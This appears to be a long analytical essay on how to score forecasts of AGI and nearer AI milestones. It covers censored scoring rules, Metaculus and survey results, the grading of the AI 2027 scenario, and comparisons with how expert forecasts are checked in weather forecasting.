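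An open forecast predicts the date of an event that has not yet happened. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, because they know only that those patients survived at least that long. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) cut the forecast off where the observation ends and then apply an ordinary scoring rule. They combine all the probability for later dates into a single outcome, "not yet". Two forecasts that agree up to the cut-off therefore get the same score, even if one expects AGI the following year and the other expects it never to arrive.

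### Two forecasters after four years

Suppose forecaster A's median date for AGI is 5 years away and forecaster B's is 40. Each thinks that the chance of AGI is the same every year until it arrives, which works out at 12.9% a year for A and 1.7% for B. The probability they give to having no AGI after $n$ years is

$$\text{A: } 0.5^{\,n/5}\qquad\text{B: } 0.5^{\,n/40}$$

A had given a 57% chance that four years would pass without AGI, and B had given 93%. The four years without AGI therefore favour B, but only by 1.6 to 1. A reader who found the two equally credible at the start should now put about 62% on B.

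A gave a 7.4% probability to AGI arriving in year five, and B gave 1.6%. If AGI does arrive that year, the result favours A by 4.6 to 1. This ratio already accounts for the four years without AGI.

The logarithmic score can be used whether or not AGI has arrived. Its penalty is $-\ln$ of the probability the forecast gave to the year of arrival or, if AGI has not arrived, to "not yet".

| What has happened | A's probability | B's probability | A's penalty | B's penalty | Favours |
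|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI after four years | 57.4% | 93.3% | 0.55 | 0.07 | B, 1.6 to 1 |
| No AGI after five years | 50.0% | 91.7% | 0.69 | 0.09 | B, 1.8 to 1 |
| AGI arrives in year five | 7.4% | 1.6% | 2.60 | 4.13 | A, 4.6 to 1 |

Two judges who disagree about whether AGI has arrived will rank A and B in opposite orders. If A and B made their forecasts at the start of 2022, year five is 2026. A judge who accepts Jensen Huang's September 2026 announcement ranks A first, and one who sides with Gary Marcus ranks B first, even though they agree on what A and B said. An undecided judge could average the two results, weighted by how likely the judge thinks it is that AGI has arrived. A then ranks first if that probability is above 28%.

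*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the logarithmic score is still proper with censoring, as long as the cut-off doesn't depend on when the event happens. A grader who waits for a company to announce AGI before checking anyone's record breaks this condition, so it is better to fix the checking dates in advance.

### Giving credit for near misses

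The logarithmic score gives no credit for being close. If AGI arrives in 2031, someone who was certain of 2032 does as badly as someone who was certain of 2090. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats a forecast of a date as a long series of yes-or-no questions, each asking whether AGI will have arrived by a particular moment, and adds up the Brier penalties for all of them. If $F(s)$ is the probability given to arrival by time $s$, and the grader checks at time $c$, the penalty is

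$$\int_0^c F(s)^2\,ds \quad\text{if AGI has not arrived}$$

$$\int_0^t F(s)^2\,ds+\int_t^c \bigl(1-F(s)\bigr)^2ds \quad\text{if it arrived at time } t$$

After four years without AGI, A's penalty is 0.28 and B's is 0.006.

The cut-off can change the ranking even when everyone agrees about what happened. Suppose AGI arrives halfway through year five. With a cut-off at the end of that year, A's penalty is 0.51 and B's is 0.43. B is still ahead because the right answer was "not yet" for most of the period. With a ten-year cut-off, A's penalty is 1.2 and B's is 4.3, which puts A ahead. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because it is the same for any cut-off after AGI arrives.

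An earlier version of the CRPS for censored data, from *Countdown Regression* (2018), stopped at the cut-off if the event had not happened by then but counted the whole future if it had. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* showed that this score is not proper, although *Countdown Regression* had described it as proper. Suppose the cut-off is four years, and B claims that if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it will certainly arrive the next day. This claim doesn't worsen B's score if AGI hasn't arrived by the cut-off, and it lets B avoid a penalty of about 25 if AGI has come earlier. The version given by Jonkers and colleagues stops at the cut-off in both cases, so B gains nothing by making the claim.

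### Early dates expire

As long as AGI hasn't arrived, the evidence against A builds up slowly. It would take 19 years without AGI to favour B by 10 to 1, whereas arrival in the first year would immediately favour A by 7.5 to 1.

Reputations change faster than this, because people tend to remember a forecast as a single year. After five years, A will seem to have been wrong, even though A thought there was a 50% chance of waiting at least that long. B's date is 40 years away, and until then only AGI's arrival can count against B. Until AGI arrives, any ranking that scores open forecasts will put first whoever gave AGI the smallest chance of arriving by now. Someone who says "never" has a perfect score until AGI arrives, and then receives an infinite logarithmic penalty.

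In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would have adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. The first answer had failed by 1992 and the second by 2022. The third has come true and will stay true whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2500. The respondents apparently weren't asked how confident they were, so the results don't show whether those who were right had good reasons or were just cautious.

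The most famous expired predictions are those of Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, and both need some correction. Simon wrote that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision*, and a bibliography in *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* treats that book and *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* as the same work, which may explain the different dates. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, depending on the edition.

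Simon said that machines would be able to do any human job, and in 1985 they still couldn't. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But that doesn't contradict the prediction, because people can keep a comparative advantage in jobs that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is even larger in other jobs.

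The case against Minsky is weaker. The forecast attributed to him, "from three to eight years", comes from a *Life* magazine article by the journalist Darrach (1970). Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw the article, and later called the quotation "made up". Other researchers in the story also complained of invented quotations, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Nobody can now establish what Minsky said, but a list of failed predictions that includes this one should mention his denial.

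Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That was wrong if a generation is 30 years, though the wording leaves some room for argument. He later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. Minsky was quoting that range by 1981, and counted from that year, it doesn't end until 2381.

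A prediction without a date is even harder to prove wrong. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Simon said that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes that the lecture appeared in *Operations Research* the following year. In the same lecture, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The chess prediction failed in 1967, but the much larger claim about the human mind can't fail in the same way because it has no deadline.

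### A thousand forecasts with one outcome

The arrival of AGI will help to compare forecasters, as the example of A and B shows, but one event isn't enough to tell whether any of them was well calibrated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also makes this point about calibration.

To test whether date forecasts are well calibrated, an analyst would normally collect forecasts of many events. About half the events should happen before the forecaster's median date, and about a tenth before the date by which the forecaster gave the event a 10% chance of happening. But the arrival of AGI is a single event, so if 900 out of a thousand experts give it less than a 10% chance before 2030 and it arrives in 2029, their forecasts should be counted as one surprise rather than 900.

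Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size. If $n$ outcomes all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they are worth about as much as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A thousand forecasts of the same event have $\rho=1$, so they are worth one. Even a thousand different questions about AI would be worth only about ten if their outcomes had a correlation of 0.1, which could easily happen if they all depended on the same chips, companies and research methods.

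Splitting the forecast into years doesn't help much either. A made four yearly forecasts of about 13%, and AGI failed to arrive each time. That is a longer record than one forecast, but it can never contain more than one "yes", and by A's own forecasts, four noes in a row were more likely than not. Under A's forecast, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived drops below 5% only after 22 years. Under B's, it takes 173 years.

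*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tests AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. The researchers can replay a saved game as often as they like to see the range of outcomes. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, the researchers can check whether it happens in about 30% of the replays. They can't check forecasts about artificial general intelligence this way, because nobody can replay the development of AI from 2020.

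### Which version of a forecast to score

Most forecasters change their minds while a question is open. Metaculus' median date for weakly general AI has moved by more than two decades since 2020. The earliest three dates below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the others come from Metaculus pages saved at different times.

| When people made the forecast | Median date | Years away |
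|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | 30 |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | 20 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 3 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 |
| Between October 2025 and July 2026 | June 2028 | About 2 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | 1 |

Most of the change came between spring 2022 and spring 2023, when the date moved almost 17 years earlier. The number of forecasters had also grown, from about 20 at the start to 747, so the table partly shows different people giving different answers. The question was still open after January 2026.

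If Metaculus settles the question in September 2027, the 2020 median will have been 23 years too late, the 2023 median 20 months too early and the July 2026 median almost exactly right. People will therefore be able to praise or criticise the forecasters by choosing which median to cite.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two ways to score a forecast. The normal score is an average over the life of the question, with each forecast weighted by how long it stood. A "spot" score uses only the forecast that stood at one chosen time. For the question on weakly general AI, that time was 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened, so the spot score would not reflect anything people have learned since.

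Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over a question's whole scheduled life, and if the question settles early, everyone scores zero for the remaining time. Without this rule, people could exploit a question that can settle early only as a "yes", such as whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030, by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the figure near the deadline. The AGI question is due to close in 2200. If Metaculus settles it in September 2027, it will have been open for only about 4% of its scheduled life, so even an excellent forecaster will get about 4% of the score they would otherwise have had.

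If everyone is scored on what they were saying two years before AGI arrived, the best strategy is to say "two years from now" every day, since the grader will look only at a day when that was correct. A better method is to save, on dates fixed in advance such as every 1 January, each person's full range of probabilities, and to score every saved version with the same cut-off.

A forecaster can keep moving a date back without forecasting badly. Forecaster A believes that the chance of AGI is the same every year, so after each year without it, A's median is again five years away. A could say "five years" for decades without changing that view. According to Muehlhauser, the statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.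 Good's estimate moved 16 years in eight, faster than A's would have, so he had probably become more pessimistic.

Changes in a good forecaster's probability of AGI by a fixed date should be hard to predict. If you expect to raise your probability for 2030 next month, you already have a reason to raise it today. A long series of moves in the same direction therefore suggests that someone is reacting too slowly to news. The median date on Metaculus moved earlier for years, then later, then earlier again, but the history of a single question is only weak evidence of slow updating.

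Some forecasts change within months. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, a group that includes Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027.

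They changed their minds mainly because of a METR report, from which they estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. If the estimate is right, the model failed a test that could be scored before AGI arrives, with a logarithmic penalty of more than 3.2. Tests like this are valuable because they let us check the reasoning behind a predicted date years before it arrives.

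Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that people were updating too quickly. He argued that METR's report was evidence about how far AI can automate AI research, but not about whether such automation would soon produce AI better than top experts in every field. That seems right. The old model missed the speed-up, which is a reason to distrust its dates for automated research but is much weaker evidence about everything that has to happen afterwards.

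### Forecasts that affect the outcome

The scores described so far assume that a forecast doesn't change what it predicts. That holds for weather forecasts, but a forecast of AGI can attract money and talent or prompt governments to regulate. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a steady rate. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies began to plan around it, because any company that fell behind that rate would lose to competitors.

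Calibration can become almost meaningless when a forecast helps make itself true. Suppose an influential forecaster can announce either a 20% or a 60% chance of AGI by 2035. If the announcement is 20%, investors lose interest and the chance really is 20%, but if it is 60%, they build more data centres and the chance really is 60%. Either forecast would be perfectly calibrated. The expected Brier penalty is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ for the first and $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ for the second, so the forecaster would get a better score by discouraging investors.

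A warning can reduce the chance of the event it predicts. Suppose the chance of AGI by a given date is 70% without a pause in AI development, but governments will pause development if the forecaster announces a chance of 50% or more, which would reduce it to 10%. Any announcement of 50% or more is then too high, and any lower one is too low. No single number can be right, but the forecaster can give a 70% chance without a pause and a 10% chance with one.

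Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same article they urge companies and governments to pause or slow AI development. If companies and governments agree to a full pause, the forecast should be cancelled, even though critics will probably list it as a failure. The forecast will be harder to grade if one company delays a model by three months for safety tests and the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2028, because Lifland and colleagues would then have to say whether three months was "substantial".

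## How forecasts of nearer AI milestones have scored

Researchers can score forecasts that AI will transcribe speech or win a mathematics medal without waiting for AGI. Several groups have checked such forecasts made between 2016 and 2026. When recent forecasts were wrong, AI had usually reached the milestone sooner than the forecasters expected.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

The 2016 edition of the survey by Grace and colleagues covered 32 narrow tasks as well as HLMI. For each task, researchers estimated the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year, whether or not any chose to try.

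An analyst scored the median answers in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. The analyst allowed a year for the laboratory's work, which left five and a half years of each forecast to check, and judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones. The researchers' answers implied about nine, so as a group they predicted the overall pace almost exactly.

The analyst scored each milestone separately, rounding its forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey. If the median answers were a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, the forecast counted as 10%. Forecasts below 10% also counted as 10%.

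| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Met by February 2023 | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The Brier score is 0.213. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.250, and a constant forecast of the 31% base rate would have scored 0.215, though nobody knew the base rate in 2016. Miscalibration was 0.018 and discrimination was 0.021, most of it from one milestone, winning the World Series of Poker. The rounding is a little unfair to the researchers, but reading the probabilities off straight lines between the survey's dates gives 0.216, which is no better. The researchers were good at judging how many of the tasks AI would manage, but much less good at judging which ones. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

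Several of the verdicts are debatable. One milestone required AI to transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy environment "as well as a typical human can". The analyst counted it as met because OpenAI's Whisper system came close to professional transcribers. A blogger planning a similar check had intended to count it as not met, thinking the standard was the best human transcribers. Another reader tried Whisper on a noisy recording, thought it did worse than a typical person, and would also have counted the milestone as not met.

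The translation milestone required AI to match a bilingual person with no special skill at translating. The blogger tried ChatGPT and thought it met this standard. The analyst decided AI had not met it after asking three bilingual friends, who all believed they were better than AI at translating web pages. Three people's opinions of their own ability are weak evidence.

These verdicts matter because both milestones had a forecast of 10%. Reversing either verdict would change that milestone's Brier penalty by 0.80 and the overall score by 0.025, about ten times the researchers' lead over the base rate. When the analyst reversed one such verdict, on whether AI could explain its play in computer games, the score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21.

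Other milestones may have been feasible but untried. The researchers gave AI an even chance of beating people at the mobile game *Angry Birds* within four years. No laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt, so the analyst counted the milestone as not met.

The next survey, in 2022, suggests that the 2016 group may have been lucky. Researchers still put several of these milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT met within months and at least one that AI had already met.

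### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

Four of the results were about AI. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is the set of exam-style questions that Metaculus uses in its stronger AGI checklist, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

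| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

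The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts thought machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, superforecasters thought 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The AI results alone are therefore weak evidence that experts are better forecasters.

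Participants did far better than a sample of the educated public, but as individuals they failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there is weak evidence that this was enough to beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Cautious rules are hard to beat on such questions, and forecasters who are slow to expect change lose little accuracy.

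The next set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, began a survey with much shorter deadlines. In it, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of them came through the site's newsletter and social media, and they expected unusually fast progress, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results.

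| Quantity | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
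| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, but the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was running, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The median of the whole group fell between the two and was almost exactly right.

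The largest benchmark miss, on Cybench, was partly the organisers' fault. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, they told respondents that the best score was 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents forecast 62%, 27 points above the figure they were given. Adding 27 points to the correct figure would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved their error.

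The survey's baseline for revenue had a similar problem. Its $4.7 billion total included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the total by December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but tripling even the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier penalty for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

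More than a third of the respondents gave 80% ranges, which allow a direct check of calibration. Across all seven quantities in the table, 77% of the ranges contained the true value, close to the 80% expected of a well-calibrated group. The figure was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. But the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes. If revenue had grown threefold, most of the revenue ranges might have contained the true value, and the same people would have looked cautious.

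People who expected slower AI progress forecast some of the same benchmarks less accurately. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts by various groups. His own forecasts are among them, because he had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
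|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
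| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd forecast higher scores than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. AI Digest's respondents had forecast a higher FrontierMath score for 2025 than he did for 2026, although they answered at least half a year earlier.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he put his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the older one, and the faster trend continued. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise by a fixed number of points in a given period. Early on, they tend to rise by a fixed ratio instead, so if a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, the trend implies that it will reach 8% next, rather than 6%.

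By Todd's count, three of his five formal forecasts were inside the ranges he had given and two were much too slow. If these were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do this badly or worse about 26% of the time. In his broader ranking, superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts missed by less, and company leaders were slightly too fast. That ranking is based on forecasts he selected, mainly about benchmarks and revenue. He also notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

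### How fast events followed *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. In February 2026, its creators compared its many specific numbers for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on the measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who did the grading, later said that the figure was more like 75% by July 2026.

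OpenAI's valuation grew at roughly one third of the predicted pace. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months, reaching that value by October. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all fifteen gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Grouping them into categories first gives between 58% and 66%. The AI Futures Project reasonably prefers the grouped figures because it thinks computing power is a less informative sign of progress than what AI can do.

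The estimate of how much AI speeds up software research is behind schedule mainly because the forecasters now think they overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. Its lower pace is therefore only partly due to slower progress.

Graders can also disagree about a single number. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. According to the AI Futures Project, the best score by then was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which is only a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's review, credits the same model with 80%, presumably from a different test set-up. It describes the prediction as "remarkably close" because a newer Claude model reached 82% at the end of September. That score is three points short of 85%, but it represents only about three quarters of the predicted gain, and it came late.

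Most of the scenario's descriptive claims were on schedule, according to its creators. For example, AI agents appeared but struggled to gain widespread use. But the scenario put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the real lead was at most about two months. A long passage on how companies train AI models was accurate, but it was already true in April 2025, and the graders admit it was an easy prediction.

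A pace can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated, because the scenario includes no probabilities. Two people could publish the same scenario, one nearly certain of it and the other thinking it only slightly more likely than many alternatives. Both would get the same pace, but only the first would have been badly overconfident.

A pace below 100% doesn't even mean that the forecasters expected progress to be too fast. As Todd points out, *AI 2027* showed the course of events that its creators thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. The gap between the two can be large, because a milestone can arrive decades late but only a few years early. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the waiting time follows a log-normal curve, a common choice for quantities with a long upper tail. If the median is $m$ and the spread is $\sigma$, the most likely waiting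 time is

$$m\,e^{-\sigma^2}$$

If a forecast for a milestone follows a lognormal distribution with a median of four years and a spread of 0.7 (the standard deviation of the logarithm), the single most likely time is about two and a half years. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, there is a 76% chance that the milestone will take longer than that, and the median pace of progress will be 61% of the pace implied by the most likely time. A well-calibrated forecaster could therefore get a result of 65%.

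A pace is more useful for revising dates. The scenario's period of very rapid progress, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by a pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, and dividing by 0.75 gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. This assumes that progress continues at the same pace. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and its adjusted range in February was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

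### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by December 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

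On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the agents had found a case in which the equations for fluid flow break down. A forecast that gave this a 5% chance gets a Brier penalty of 0.90 and a logarithmic penalty of 3.0. Aidan McLau's 60% forecast for 2025 counted as a miss and was about eight months early, while the researchers' median forecast of 2054 was 28 years late. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few other people to expect something like this, in July 2025. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

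The forecasters were surprised again ten weeks later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. He had found the proof, which has 17 million lines of computer-readable code, with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs.

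Just before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be solved in about 2035, and in July their date had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that many of them had probably not updated their answers recently, so their real expectations may have been somewhat earlier. Claude did no better when someone asked it about the chance of such a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05%, which has a logarithmic penalty of 7.6, and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Among other mistakes, Claude overlooked the possibility that the person was asking because a proof had already been found.

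Expectations then swung the other way, and within about a week the price on a real-money prediction market for a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is a Millennium Prize problem and the most famous open problem in computer science. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

Wording affects these forecasts as much as it affects forecasts of AGI. The Navier–Stokes proof settled any question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, but a question about whether anyone will receive the prize could stay open for years. The prize money was still unclaimed in December 2026, and Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend to seek it. A forecaster who gave an AI a 5% chance of winning the prize in 2026 might therefore score very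 well, despite being as surprised by the proof as everyone else.

### One mistake or many

On the face of it, the tournament's AI results are strong evidence that experts understood AI better than superforecasters. The experts gave the four outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability. If the four were independent, the evidence in the experts' favour would be the product,

$$2.3\times3.5\times2.2\times3.7\approx 65$$

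or 65 to 1. But the results were far from independent. Better language models raised the scores on all the tests, so anyone who underestimated the models in 2022 was likely to miss on all of them. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the evidence is worth about as much as one typical ratio, or roughly 3 to 1.

The same caution applies to the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores tend to rise together, perhaps because they depend on the same underlying ability. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.7, five benchmarks would provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Todd's many misses may likewise come largely from one wrong assumption, that the faster trend since 2024 would slow down.

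Superforecasters have kept underestimating AI after seeing earlier results, which makes the mistake harder to excuse. They underestimated AI in 2022 and revenue in the forecasts that Todd reviewed, and they were part of an elite group that gave a Millennium solution a 5% chance in the summer of 2026. By then they had seen AI win Olympiad gold and raise its FrontierMath score from 2% to at least 40%. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well on other subjects keep producing forecasts of AI that are too slow, though he adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. The Millennium forecast alone isn't conclusive, but together with the earlier rounds it makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

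Some company leaders have made the opposite mistake, predicting milestones too early. Of the four misses on AI Forecast Ledger's list, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the one about AI writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman made the one about AI agents. Todd found that when leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen. Progress was therefore 33% to 100% as fast as they predicted, a range that includes the figures for *AI 2027*. Leaders were much closer than the researchers who expected a famous proof in 2054, but a business that hired or fired people because of a six-month forecast might still have acted a year too early.

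The errors also vary with what people were forecasting. AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks, far too low on revenue and more than three times too high on public concern. *AI 2027*'s largest error by July 2026 was also about public attention to AI, which had grown less than the scenario predicted. The respondents may have done better on benchmarks because they had years of scores to extrapolate but much less data on sales or opinion. Sales and opinion also depend on customers and voters, who can react differently to the same technology. Moving every date earlier would have improved the forecasts of revenue and mathematics but worsened those of public concern, SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's value.

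The usual direction of the error has changed over time. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Over the next five years, progress tended to be faster than forecast, so anyone who had responded to the analysis by pushing their dates back would have been even less prepared.

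## How expert judgement is checked in weather, politics, intelligence and risk analysis

AI forecasts have a short record, and many of the outcomes are linked. Researchers in several other fields have been checking experts' predictions for decades, often against thousands of separate outcomes. Their methods work well under certain conditions, but forecasts of AGI meet few of those conditions.

### Weather

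In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 weather forecasts, each labelled with his confidence in it. The "almost certain" forecasts came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of early research, gives these figures. Cooke could tell safer forecasts from riskier ones, but nobody can measure his calibration because he didn't say what percentage "doubtful" stood for.

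American forecasters later tried giving their forecasts as percentages. In a 1951 study, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain or snow for 1,095 twelve-hour periods, and most of the probabilities were too high. The forecasters may have been hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. In 1965 the US weather service began including a percentage chance of rain in its public forecasts nationwide.

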